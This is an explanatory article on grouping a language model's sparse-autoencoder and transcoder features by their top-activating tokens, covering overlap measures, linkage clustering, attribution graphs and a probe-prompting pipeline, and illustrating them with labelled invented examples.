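# Grouping a language model's features by the tokens that activate them most: methods, cohesion measures and limits

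## What are model features, and why group them?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a language model turns input text into output text. One widely used technique splits the model's internal activity into features, units that are each active on some texts and inactive on most others. A single model can yield millions of features, so researchers group them, often by the words that activate them most strongly, hoping that each group corresponds to one concept the model uses. There is little published evidence on whether the groups do correspond to such concepts, and most of it is recent.

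### Tokens, activations and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and special characters. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, a public web tool for inspecting models, shows how Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, splits the much-studied prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" into ten tokens, one for each of the nine words and one for the colon, with a special marker in front. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called its activations. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each position with units called neurons. At the end, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

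Studying a model's activations one neuron at a time works badly, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect that part of the cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The overlap between combinations does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once. If that is right, the natural unit to study is a direction in the space of activations. A feature is one such direction, and its activation value at each token measures its strength there. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models really consist of features or whether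 features are just a convenient description after the fact.

To find the directions, researchers train a second, much simpler network on the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder turns the activation vector x at one token into feature activations:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

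Here wᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers for feature i, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, what the feature adds when it is active, and c is a constant. Training makes the following quantity small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. Each fᵢ is multiplied by the length of dᵢ because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ, without changing the reconstruction. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a high value loses information and a low one leaves too many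 features active to interpret.

This invented example has an input of two numbers and three features. Let x = (3, 1), and let the encoder have w₁ = (1, 0) with b₁ = −1, w₂ = (0, 1) with b₂ = −1, and w₃ = (−1, 1) with b₃ = 0. The sums are 2, 0 and −2, so after the ReLU only the first feature is active, at 2. If d₁ = (1.5, 0.5) and c is zero, the decoder returns 2 × (1.5, 0.5) = (3, 1), which reconstructs x exactly from one feature. The penalty is λ × 2 × 1.58, or about 3.16λ, where 1.58 is the length of d₁.

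The full set of features learned in this way is called a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on a token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

Transcoders are the other common source of features. A transcoder has a sparse design similar to an autoencoder's, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, rather than to reconstruct its own input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe it as a wider, sparsely activating stand-in for the MLP layer, so its features can be used as steps when tracing a computation.

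### Reading a feature from its top tokens

Training doesn't assign meanings to features, so researchers do this afterwards. The simplest method is to run a large body of text through the model and sort the tokens by how strongly they activate the feature. The highest-ranked tokens are the feature's top-activating tokens. Shu and colleagues describe the same procedure for whole passages, selecting the K text spans with the largest total response along the feature's direction, where K is a chosen number. In a single prompt, the token where the feature is most active is called the peak token. Both kinds of token have to be read with the surrounding text, because the same word can activate a feature in one passage and leave it inactive in another.

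Templeton and colleagues print five excerpts from the twenty texts that most strongly activate feature 31,164,353 in the 34-million-feature dictionary. All five contain the words "Golden Gate Bridge", but their topics include a park next to the bridge, a security watch, another structure with similar colouring, and a plan to arrive before sunset. A researcher who sees this pattern will conclude that the feature responds to the bridge itself, not to parks or sunsets. At weaker activations, the feature also responds to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments, so the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits its strongest activations better than its weakest.

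Templeton and colleagues then checked this interpretation on a larger sample. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 texts that activate the feature fitted the description, and the texts with strong activations all fitted well. This is evidence of specificity, meaning that the bridge is present when the feature is strongly active. They had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is whether the feature becomes active every time the bridge comes up. They also chose this feature because it was easy to interpret, so we can't generalize from it to the average feature.

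One feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary responds to transit infrastructure, and its top texts include one about a bridge that is a bottleneck because every train line has to cross it. Another feature responds to a bridge that is a San Francisco landmark. A list containing only the word "bridge" could belong to either feature, so the surrounding sentences are needed to tell them apart.

### Why a single feature is an awkward unit

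The most obvious difficulty is the number of features. Bricken and colleagues had already extracted up to 131,072 features from a layer of 512 neurons. In the 34-million-feature dictionary, about 65% of the features never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens, but that still leaves roughly 12 million, too many for any team to interpret by hand.

Several features can also share one subject. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, gave a model the start of an invented organisation's acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and found three separate features active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes with the word "during", and found no feature active on all twelve. Features tended to be narrower in larger dictionaries, a pattern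 that researchers call feature splitting. Someone who studied only one of the "during" features would miss most of the cases where the model produces the word.

A single feature can also respond to unrelated things, because dictionaries reduce polysemanticity without removing it. Ameisen and colleagues show a feature that responds to the name "Michael Jordan" but more strongly to the word "synergy". The feature was active when the model answered a question about Jordan's sport, but a researcher who labelled it from its top tokens would not think of basketball.

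### The Dallas prompt and its graph

Researchers face all these difficulties when they try to explain a single answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked whether the model reaches this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or by a memorised shortcut. They used a dictionary of 30 million features from a cross-layer transcoder, a variant in which each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

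They used an attribution graph, which shows the features that contributed to one output and how those features influenced each other. Its nodes are the features active on the prompt, the prompt's tokens, the candidate output tokens and some error nodes, which represent what the transcoder failed to reproduce. The weight of an arrow from one feature to another is the source feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. The weights of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold that determines whether it becomes active. The method holds the attention patterns fixed to make this sum work, so the graph does not explain why information moved from one token to another.

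The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues prune the weak ones, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researcher does the last simplification by hand, grouping related features and treating each group as one node, called a supernode.

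For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues formed supernodes with labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "say" groups contain output-promoting features, which raise the probability of an upcoming word. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" feeds "Texas", "capital" feeds "say a capital", and both "Texas" and "say a capital" feed "say Austin". The graph shows this two-step route alongside a shortcut. The two-step route would be very hard to see among the individual features.

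Ameisen and colleagues say that how they grouped features depended on the point they wanted to make. Sometimes they grouped features that were active in similar contexts, and sometimes features with similar effects on the output or similar incoming and outgoing connections in the graph. They tried clustering features automatically, by decoder direction and by graph connections, but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how coherent their groups, or supernodes, were and left readers to judge. They say that grouping by hand is laborious and probably loses information.

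Manual analysis takes an experienced analyst about two hours per prompt, according to *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025). This estimate is rough because it comes from a remark on a Neuronpedia podcast, not a timing study. Newcomers can take far longer. In a LessWrong post with the same title, Birardi recalls printing out the activations for the Dallas graph and annotating them by hand over several days. According to a 2026 revision of the paper, written with Gonçalo Paulo, Birardi's Gemma-2-2B graphs typically had 600 to 5,000 nodes, and keeping only the most influential features still left 200 to 700 per prompt.

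The Dallas example is also a success that Lindsey and colleagues chose to show. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Three claims behind a group

A researcher who groups some features under the label "Texas" could be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the features respond to the same text, which anyone with the dictionary and a body of text can check by counting. The second is that people see one concept in the group. A person, or a language model standing in for one, has to judge this. The strongest is that the model uses the features together to do one job in producing an answer. Testing this requires an intervention, because counting and labelling cannot establish it. For example, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, and the model answered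 "Sacramento".

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others, as the examples above show. The three "Digital" features respond to the same word, and almost any reader would give them the same label. They also work together on that prompt, where the model's task was to complete an acronym. But the task depended on "Digital" beginning with a D, so the concept a reader would name played no part.

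"Capital" and "say a capital" differ in another way, because they sit at different steps in the graph and one feeds the other. A reader might well group both under the concept of a capital city, but merging them would erase part of the mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues were trying to describe.

The "synergy" feature is the hardest case for methods that start from top tokens. Over a large body of text it does not look like a Michael Jordan feature, so grouping by top-activating tokens would probably put it elsewhere. Ameisen and colleagues still included it in the supernode for Jordan and other celebrities, because on the one prompt they were analyzing it shared the relevant aspect with the other features. The graph does not show whether it belongs in that group on other prompts.

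## How are features grouped by their top-activating tokens?

A researcher lists each feature's top-activating tokens and groups features whose lists share enough tokens. No standard method has emerged. Published versions differ in the text they use, the length of the lists, how they measure overlap and how they form groups. Most are one step in a project with another aim.

### Building the token lists

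The researcher first chooses a corpus, the text to run through the model. A feature's list can only contain tokens from that text, so a small corpus gives poor lists for features that respond to rare subjects. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) recorded activations on about 30,000 tokens of web text for its smallest models, fewer than the 32,768 features in each dictionary. The paper reports that its results, which concern similarities between models, did not change drastically with other amounts of text. The kind of text also matters. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which neurons in the BERT model showed a consistent pattern in one dataset and responded to different concepts in another.

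The researcher then records each feature's top-activating tokens and the passages around them. If a feature's twenty strongest activations all fall on "Texas", ranking positions in the text gives a list with only one distinct token. Ranking distinct tokens is better, for example by average activation, as *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) does for neurons in GPT2-XL. That paper keeps 100 tokens per neuron, while Lan and colleagues look at only the top five. Longer lists include weaker activations, where a feature's meaning is often broader, as it was for the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

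Token lists can be made without a corpus. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* describes a tool for the Gemma-2B model that compares a feature's direction with the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. At first, about a hundred tokens near the average embedding appeared on almost every list. The tool therefore divides each token's distance from the feature by its distance from the average, so those tokens rank lower. This works well for features that respond to one word or string of letters, but it ignores context, which the tool's author acknowledged as a serious drawback.

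Here is a constructed example with five invented features and five tokens each:

| Feature | Top-activating tokens | Peak token |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Texas, Dallas, Austin, Houston, Texan | Texas |
| F2 | Texas, Dallas, Austin, Houston, state | Texas |
| F3 | Texas, Austin, capital, state, Sacramento | Austin |
| F4 | is, was, the, in, at | is |
| F5 | is, was, the, are, be | is |

F4 promotes the output "Austin", so it fires on the small words that tend to come just before a place name. F5 detects verbs of being, and "the" on its list is minor noise.

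### Spelling variants and common words

Models often have separate tokens for "Texas", "texas" and "Texas" with a space in front. If the researcher counts these separately, two features with the same meaning can share fewer tokens than they should. Merging forms that differ only in spaces is fairly safe, but merging forms that differ in capitalization can lose information. The three "Digital" features that Ameisen and colleagues found responded to the word in different cases, and a merged list would hide part of that difference.

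Related words such as "Texas" and "Texan" are harder to decide. One possible guide is a string similarity that *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses to score how alike a single feature's top tokens are:

1 − d(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

Here d(a, b) is the number of single-character edits needed to turn string a into string b, and |a| is the length of a. "Texas" and "Texan" score 0.8. But "Austin" and "Houston" score 0.57, so merging all pairs that score above 0.5 would group the names of two different cities as one token. The example below keeps all the tokens separate.

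Very common tokens cause a different problem, because features can share them without having much else in common. A standard remedy gives each token a weight that falls as the token becomes more common:

w(t) = log(N / n(t))

N is the number of features, and n(t) is the number of features with token t on their lists. *Unsupervised Extraction of Phenotypes from Cancer Clinical Notes for Association Studies* (2019) uses the same formula to weight words in medical notes, but counts sentences instead of features. N has to be large for the weights to make sense. For example, among the five invented features, "Texas" is on three lists and "is" is on two, so the formula would give "Texas" the lower weight.

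Lan and colleagues removed features whose top five tokens were end-of-text or padding markers, spaces, new lines or punctuation, because matching such features between models had greatly lowered their similarity scores. Typically, about 20% of the matched pairs remained after this filter and another that removed many-to-one matches. Groups made after this kind of filtering provide little information about the rest of the dictionary.

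### Measuring the overlap

The simplest measure of token overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

F1 and F2 share four of six tokens, which gives 4/6, or 0.67. A weighted version sums the tokens' weights instead of counting the tokens.

The Jaccard index takes no account of how often a feature fires on each token. Cosine similarity does. Let cᵢ(t) be the number of strong activations of feature i on token t. Then:

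cos(i, j) = Σₜ w(t)² cᵢ(t) cⱼ(t) / ( √Σₜ (w(t) cᵢ(t))² × √Σₜ (w(t) cⱼ(t))² )

The result is 1 when the weighted counts are in the same proportions and 0 when the features share no tokens. With every count and weight set to 1, the example gives these values:

| Pair | Shared tokens | Tokens on either list | Jaccard | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1–F2 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| F1–F3 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
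| F2–F3 | 3 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| F4–F5 | 3 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| All others | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The two columns rank the pairs identically, as they always do when the lists have equal length and equal counts. If two lists of k tokens share s, the Jaccard index is s/(2k − s) and the cosine is s/k. Switching between the two measures therefore only requires adjusting the threshold, with a Jaccard index of 0.4 corresponding to a cosine of 0.57. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) defines two more measures, the Dice score and the overlap coefficient, for comparing when features fire. For token lists of equal length, both also equal s/k.

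Unequal counts can greatly reduce the cosine similarity between two features without changing their Jaccard index. Suppose F1 fires sixteen times on "Texas" and once on each of its other tokens, while F2 fires sixteen times on "Dallas" and once on each of its others. Their Jaccard index is still 0.67, but their cosine similarity drops from 0.8 to 0.13.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes five features from one dictionary that broadly concern coffee. Some of the same coffee words activate them, but each feature seems to respond more strongly to words from its own narrower area. Comparing plain lists of these words would lose that difference, but using activation strengths instead of counts would keep some of it.

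### Forming the groups

The overlaps compare two features at a time, so the researcher needs a rule for building larger groups. Most rules of this kind start with every feature in a group of its own and repeatedly merge the two most similar groups, stopping when no pair of groups reaches a chosen threshold. They differ in how they measure the similarity of two groups:

- Single linkage takes the highest overlap between a member of one group and a member of the other.
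- Average linkage takes the mean of all those overlaps.
- Complete linkage takes the lowest.

With the Jaccard index and a threshold of 0.4, single, average and complete linkage all merge F1 with F2 first (0.67) and also merge F4 with F5 (0.43). They give different results for F3, whose overlap is 0.25 with F1 and 0.43 with F2. Single linkage uses the higher value, 0.43, and adds F3 to the first group, so the groups are {F1, F2, F3} and {F4, F5}. Average linkage uses the mean, 0.34, and complete linkage uses the lower value, 0.25, both below the threshold, so F3 stays on its own.

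A reader might reasonably prefer either result. F3 has Texas on its list, but "capital" and "Sacramento" suggest that it responds to state capitals. Single linkage is prone to chaining, in which each feature resembles the next but the first and last have little in common. In a large dictionary, a chain could run from Texas through state capitals to California, with each step looking reasonable.

Some researchers set the number of groups instead of a threshold. *ConceptViz* (2025), a visual tool for exploring features, divides a dictionary into 10, 30 or 90 groups. It uses Ward linkage, which chooses each merge to add as little variance within groups as possible, and labels each group with its five most distinctive terms. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026), a language model writes a one-sentence caption for each feature from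 its highest-activating snippets. The instructions for sorting features require an exact number of groups and forbid leaving any feature out, so even a feature that resembles no other must be assigned to a group, whereas a threshold would allow it to stay alone.

The other group in the example, F4 and F5, is a mistake. F4 helps the model to say "Austin", whereas F5 detects a kind of verb. In the Dallas graph, F4 would belong in the "say Austin" supernode and F5 would not. The procedure joins them because the lists record only where features fire, not what they do to the output. Their peak tokens don't distinguish them either, since both are "is". No other threshold gives a better grouping. F4 and F5 have exactly the same overlap as F2 and F3, so under single linkage any threshold that separates F4 from F5 also separates F3 from the Texas features. Under average or complete linkage, F4 and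 F5 merge before F3 joins anything.

Down-weighting common tokens doesn't reliably fix this either. The weights appear in both the numerator and denominator of the Jaccard fraction, so if all seven function words are equally common, the weights cancel and the overlap stays at 0.43. If the three shared words have half the weight of the other four, the overlap falls to 3/11, or 0.27, and the features separate. But they separate only because "in", "at", "are" and "be" are rarer, regardless of the difference in their roles.

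Function words are also a problem in real dictionaries. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares 474 pairs of features for Gemma-2-2B, each pair matched on a token across two differently trained dictionaries. The features' causal importance was consistent across the two dictionaries for 93% of code and maths tokens, but for only 29% of function words. The paper attributes this to function words being frequent enough for several features to share them. If that is right, pairs with lists like those of F4 and F5 should be fairly common, and which pairs appear will depend on the dictionary.

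A group of features may match a word class even if none of them responds to the class as a whole. According to *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), if a class has only a few words and they don't change form, a few features that each respond to one word form are enough to cover it.

### Adding context

Foote and colleagues measured how much a list of tokens leaves out by trying to predict where neurons in a six-layer model would fire on new passages. They studied neurons rather than dictionary features. One method used a table of the tokens that had previously activated each neuron, without any context. It caught 89% of the real firings in the first layer and 81% in the last, but only 45% of its predictions were right in the first layer and 20% in the last. Two neurons with the same token list may therefore fire in quite different places, especially in later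 layers.

One way to add context is to turn each recorded passage into an embedding, a vector that represents its content, and average these vectors for each feature. If mᵢ is the average for feature i, a combined score is:

S(i, j) = α J(i, j) + (1 − α) cos(mᵢ, mⱼ)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the tokens count, and it has no established value. Suppose F4's passages are mostly about Texas and F5's cover many topics, so the cosine of their averages is only 0.2. With α at 0.5, their score is 0.31, and a threshold of 0.4 now separates them. But the same change can create a new error. If the cosine between F4's and F1's averages is 0.9, those two features score 0.45 even though they share no tokens. F4 would join the Texas features, and the group would mix the step where the model represents Texas with the step where it prepares to say "Austin".

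Averaging also obscures the separate uses of a feature that has more than one. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) keeps the examples separate. For each passage that strongly activates a neuron, the method takes the vector h that reaches the neuron's layer at the activating token and multiplies it, entry by entry, by the neuron's input weights w. The product h ⊙ w emphasises the parts of the context that the neuron responds to. The distance between two examples is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their products, and linkage clustering merges examples up to a distance of 0.5.

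Foote applied this to GPT-2 Small, using up to 100 examples per neuron, each reaching at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation. The examples for one neuron in the seventh layer split into six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events. For another neuron, examples of the main use outnumbered those of a rare second use by almost 50 to 1, so a short list of top tokens would probably have missed the second. Across the model, multiplying by the weights reduced the typical distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and raised the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. Tighter clusters do not prove that the groupings are more meaningful, though, and most of the evidence that the clusters make sense comes from individual examples. Foote's tool also links similar clusters from different neurons, so a neuron with two uses can have a separate set of linked clusters for each.

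### Published groupings

In *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023) applied the same idea to image classifiers. They grouped feature maps, which are grids of activations that each respond to one learned pattern. They divided every image into patches, fed the patches to the network, and recorded the position of the patch that activated each map most. They combined each map's positions across all the images into one vector, then grouped the vectors with k-means, a method that sorts vectors into a fixed number of groups around central points. They call the results Maximal Activation Groups.

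The researchers obtained 9 groups for one network and 11 for another, using 512 pictures of cats and dogs. Twenty-four people looked at the regions that mattered for some of these groups and largely agreed on parts such as eyes and muzzles. The groups were less clear in two networks that distinguish warblers from sparrows, where no bird part accounted for more than 17% of a group's images in the researchers' own visualisations.

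In a language model, the nearest equivalent of the strongest patch is the peak token in each prompt. Grouping the constructed example by peak tokens gives {F1, F2}, {F3} and {F4, F5}. These are the same groups that average linkage gives, so F4 and F5 are still wrongly grouped together. Image models have the same problem in principle, because two feature maps can peak on the same patch for different reasons.

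*Neuron to Graph* is an early example of grouping a language model's neurons by token overlap, and its threshold is very strict. Foote and colleagues compared every pair of neurons in a six-layer model on two lists: the tokens that activate each neuron and the earlier tokens it needs as context. To find the context tokens, they shortened each passage as far as possible while keeping at least half of the activation, then replaced the remaining tokens one at a time to see which ones affected the activation. Of roughly 170 million possible pairs, only 60 overlapped by more than 90% on both lists. One pair, from the second and fifth layers, had identical graphs. A threshold that high finds near-duplicates, and it would have rejected every pair in the constructed example.

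Lan and colleagues used preselected keywords to group dictionary features by topic. A feature joined the emotions group if its top five tokens included a word such as "rage". In one comparison of two small Pythia models, this gave 228 matched features for time, 126 for the calendar, 46 for nature, 32 for countries, 31 for people and roles, and 24 for emotions. Within each group, features were arranged much more similarly across the two models than random matching produced, although in a comparison of two Gemma models the result for the countries group missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance. This is some evidence that the groups reflect structure shared by different models. But because the researchers supplied the concepts, the method cannot discover any they did not list.

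Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) report the closest published test of the overlap formulas in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*. They studied 2,048 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small, using about 79,000 tokens of artificial text that included code, web addresses, emails and passages in five languages. For each feature, they listed the 30 most frequent tokens in short windows around its strong activations, so the lists mix activating tokens with neighbouring ones. They then used k-means to sort the features into ten groups, trying several similarity measures in turn.

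Each feature was labelled by the kind of character that dominated its token list, such as letters or punctuation. The groupings were then scored by the share of features whose label matched the most common one in their group. Grouping by cosine similarity of token counts scored 0.85, by the Jaccard index 0.84, and by decoder direction 0.75. The score for decoder direction is probably no better than that of a single group containing every feature, since about three quarters of the features appear to have had the punctuation label. Grouping by decoder direction also produced no group in which letters were the most common label.

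The token measures did better than that, but they had an advantage because the labels came from the same tokens as the groups. The labels are also very coarse. All five features in the constructed example would count as alphabetic, so any grouping of them, even one that put F1 with F5, would get a perfect score.

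## What do deliberately varied prompts add to the grouping?

Token lists could not separate F4, which promotes "Austin", from F5, which detects verbs of being. Both features peak on "is", so changing the words around it might separate them, since only F4's activation should change. Birardi and Paulo group features this way in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, using probe prompts, which are short sentences that each bring out one concept while keeping roughly the same form. Their paper revises Birardi's 2025 paper and changes some settings, but both versions apply the method to attribution graphs of Gemma-2-2B for short factual prompts.

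### From one prompt to several probes

The pipeline starts with the attribution graph of a single prompt, called the seed prompt. Each feature has an influence score, its signed contribution to the target output. The pipeline ranks features by the absolute value of this score, so it can keep features that work against the answer as well as those that support it. It keeps the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total. In 2025 Birardi set the share between 0.60 and 0.80 and studied 39 features for the Dallas prompt. The revision's default of 0.95 leaves 1,182 features for the same prompt.

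A language model then reads the seed prompt and proposes concepts, each with a short label, a category and a description. Each probe combines these parts in a fixed order, as in "entity: A city in Texas, USA is Dallas", one of Birardi's five probes for the Dallas prompt. The other four ended with "is Austin", "is Texas", "is the capital city" and "is the state containing". The concept always follows "is", as the answer does in the seed prompt. Birardi had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the probes, then checked them by hand and rejected any that were malformed or repeated another's meaning. The revision uses four or five probes per seed prompt.

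Next, the pipeline records each selected feature's activation at every token of every probe. For 40 features and five probes, this takes 10 to 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The whole process takes 14 to 24 minutes for a graph of that size, compared with roughly two hours by hand.

Probes share a similar sentence form, so a change in a feature's response is easier to link to the change of concept than it would be in a large body of text. They also let the researcher test rare subjects without having to find them in existing text. But five sentences are a tiny sample of the contexts in which a feature could fire, so the researcher will probably miss any second, unrelated use.

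### Summarising a feature's responses

The pipeline reduces each feature's responses to a set of numbers called an activation signature. Four of these numbers do most of the work:

- **Peak consistency** is the share of probes in which the feature peaks on its most common peak token. A feature that peaks on "Texas" in four probes and "Dallas" in the fifth scores 0.8.
- **The number of distinct peaks** is how many different peak tokens the feature has across the probes. The same feature has two.
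- **The function-word share** is the share of probes in which the peak falls on a grammatical word, such as "is" or "the", instead of a content word, such as "Texas".
- **The sparsity ratio** measures how concentrated the activation is within a probe.

The formula for the sparsity ratio is:

sparsity = (peak − mean) / peak

Here "peak" is the feature's highest activation in the probe and "mean" is its average activation over the probe's tokens. In a ten-token probe, a feature with an activation of 10 on one token and zero on the rest has a mean of 1, so its ratio is 0.9. If the other nine activations were 6 instead of zero, the mean would be 6.4 and the ratio would fall to 0.36. The pipeline takes the median ratio across the probes.

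The other measures are coarse because, with five probes, any share can change only in steps of 0.2. A threshold of 0.90 therefore requires all five to agree.

The signature also records how similar a feature's activation on each probe is to its pattern on the seed prompt, and how much that activation differs from a baseline. The thresholds that assign roles don't use either number.

The signatures do not seem to depend much on wording. Birardi and Paulo wrote five differently phrased prompts for each of 97 subjects, including US states, books, products and paintings. Across the phrasings, features peaked on the same token 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the domain, and on the same kind of token 93% to 99% of the time. But all five phrasings had the same answer, so this is an easier test than changing the subject.

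### Four roles and their thresholds

The signature determines which of four roles a feature receives. The 2025 paper lists the rules in this order:

| Role | Intended meaning | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic (Dictionary) | Detects a single word or name | Peak consistency of at least 0.80, and no more than one distinct peak |
| Semantic (Concept) | Detects several related content words | Layer 3 or below, or semantic confidence of at least 0.50 |
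| Relationship | Responds across a whole phrase | Median sparsity below 0.45 |
| Say-X | Promotes a coming word | Function-word share of at least 50%, functional confidence of at least 0.90, and layer 7 or above |

The two confidence scores are meant to show how reliably a feature peaks on content words or on function words. Birardi defines them loosely, in one place as the reliability of the peak type and in another, for functional confidence, as "classifier confidence of functional behavior", although the method uses no trained classifier. Anyone reproducing the roles would need the published code to see how the scores are defined.

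The Dictionary rule's 0.80 threshold for peak consistency seems redundant, because a feature with only one distinct peak has a peak consistency of 1 by definition. The threshold can make a difference only if the code counts the two measures over different probes or different kinds of token.

Features can satisfy more than one rule. For instance, every feature in the first few layers meets the Concept condition, and Relationship features also tend to be in early layers. The 2025 paper resolves such conflicts by choosing the role with the highest weighted score, which combines peak consistency (0.4), the confidence score of the role (0.3), how well the layer fits the role (0.2) and the consistency of the sparsity ratio (0.1). The revision describes the rules as a decision tree and mentions a fallback branch that also assigns features to the Dictionary role. According to its appendix, this branch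 combines two different populations of features, so the label "Dictionary" does not always mean a clean detector of one word.

The pipeline groups a feature only if it meets its role's conditions on at least 60% of the probes. In 2025 this rule removed about 5% to 10% of the candidates.

The pipeline then names each remaining feature. It names a Semantic feature after the content word on which it peaks most strongly, and a Say-X feature after the word it seems to promote. For a Relationship feature, it adds up the activation on each word in a set vocabulary across all the probes and uses the word with the highest total. Features with the same role and name become one supernode. In Birardi's first analysis of the Dallas prompt, the 39 features formed 13 supernodes. The largest, "Say (Austin)", had 11 features from layers 7 to 22, while "Texas" had five from layers 0 to 20.

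### The "Say capital" feature

Feature 74108, in layer 20, is Birardi's main example of what the probes reveal. On the Dallas prompt alone, it could be mistaken for a detector of "is". Across the probes, it fires on both "is" and "the", and its highest activation, 63.31, is on the word just before "capital". Birardi concludes that the feature promotes "capital" and labels it "Say (capital)".

To find the promoted word, the pipeline looks for the nearest content word within seven tokens of the peak. The direction of the search depends on the function word at the peak. The pipeline searches forward from "is", "has" or "the", back from a possessive "'s", and both ways from "and" or a comma. In the probe ending "is the capital city", a forward search from "the" finds "capital". A forward search needs the extra words in the probes because the seed prompt ends at "is", with nothing after it to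 find.

This shows that the feature is more than a detector of "is", but the probes don't fully support its label. Only one of the five has its peak right before "capital". In the probe "The capital city of Texas is Austin", the word after the peak is "Austin". The label therefore seems to be based on the strongest peak rather than on a pattern across the probes.

An explanation that fits at least as well is that the feature promotes the names of capital cities, like the "say a capital" features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. That would explain why it matters on the Dallas prompt, where the next word is "Austin" and not "capital". Probes ending in "is Paris" and "is Marseille" would help decide between the two explanations, but measuring which output words the feature makes more likely would be a more direct test.

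### F4 and F5 on the same probes

Suppose that F4 and F5 both peak on "is" in all five Dallas probes, with these invented activations:

| End of the probe | F4 on "is" | F5 on "is" |
|---|---|---|
| is Dallas | 3 | 11 |
| is Austin | 20 | 12 |
| is Texas | 4 | 11 |
| is the capital city | 2 | 10 |
| is the state containing | 2 | 11 |

The varied prompts reveal a difference between F4 and F5 that the token lists did not show. In the table, F4 is strong only before "Austin", while F5 hardly changes.

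The rules barely use it, though. Both features have a peak consistency of 1, one distinct peak and a function-word share of 100%. If both also have concentrated activations, the rules can assign them different roles only by layer. If F4 is in layer 18 and F5 is in layer 0, F5 is too early to be a Say-X feature, so the pipeline can name F4 "Say (Austin)" and F5 "is". On the Dallas prompt, seven real features from layer 0 did form a supernode called "is".

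If F5 were also in layer 18, the two would get the same role. The search would also give them the same name if it followed the strongest peak, because F5's highest value, 12, happens to come before "Austin". The pipeline would then merge them, as the token lists did. A rule that compared activation strength across the probes would keep them separate.

Peaks also can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the probability of the next word. Suppose a third feature, F6, has the same activations as F4 but makes "Austin" less likely. The pipeline would label it "Say (Austin)" too, and none of Birardi's four roles covers suppression. *ADAG* (2026), another method for grouping features in attribution graphs, compares features by their effects as well as their inputs. It reports that features with similar inputs often have opposing effects on the output, so cases like F6 may not be rare. *LLMs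 Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses GPT-5 mini to form the groups and instructs it to separate features for X, features that say X and features that suppress X.

### English words, layer numbers and hand-set thresholds

The function-word share depends on a fixed list of English words. Birardi says the list has about 87 words, but the paper prints only 71 entries, with "for" and "that" each appearing twice. The pipeline uses this list to classify peaks, so if "is" were missing, a feature that peaks on "is" would count as a content-word detector.

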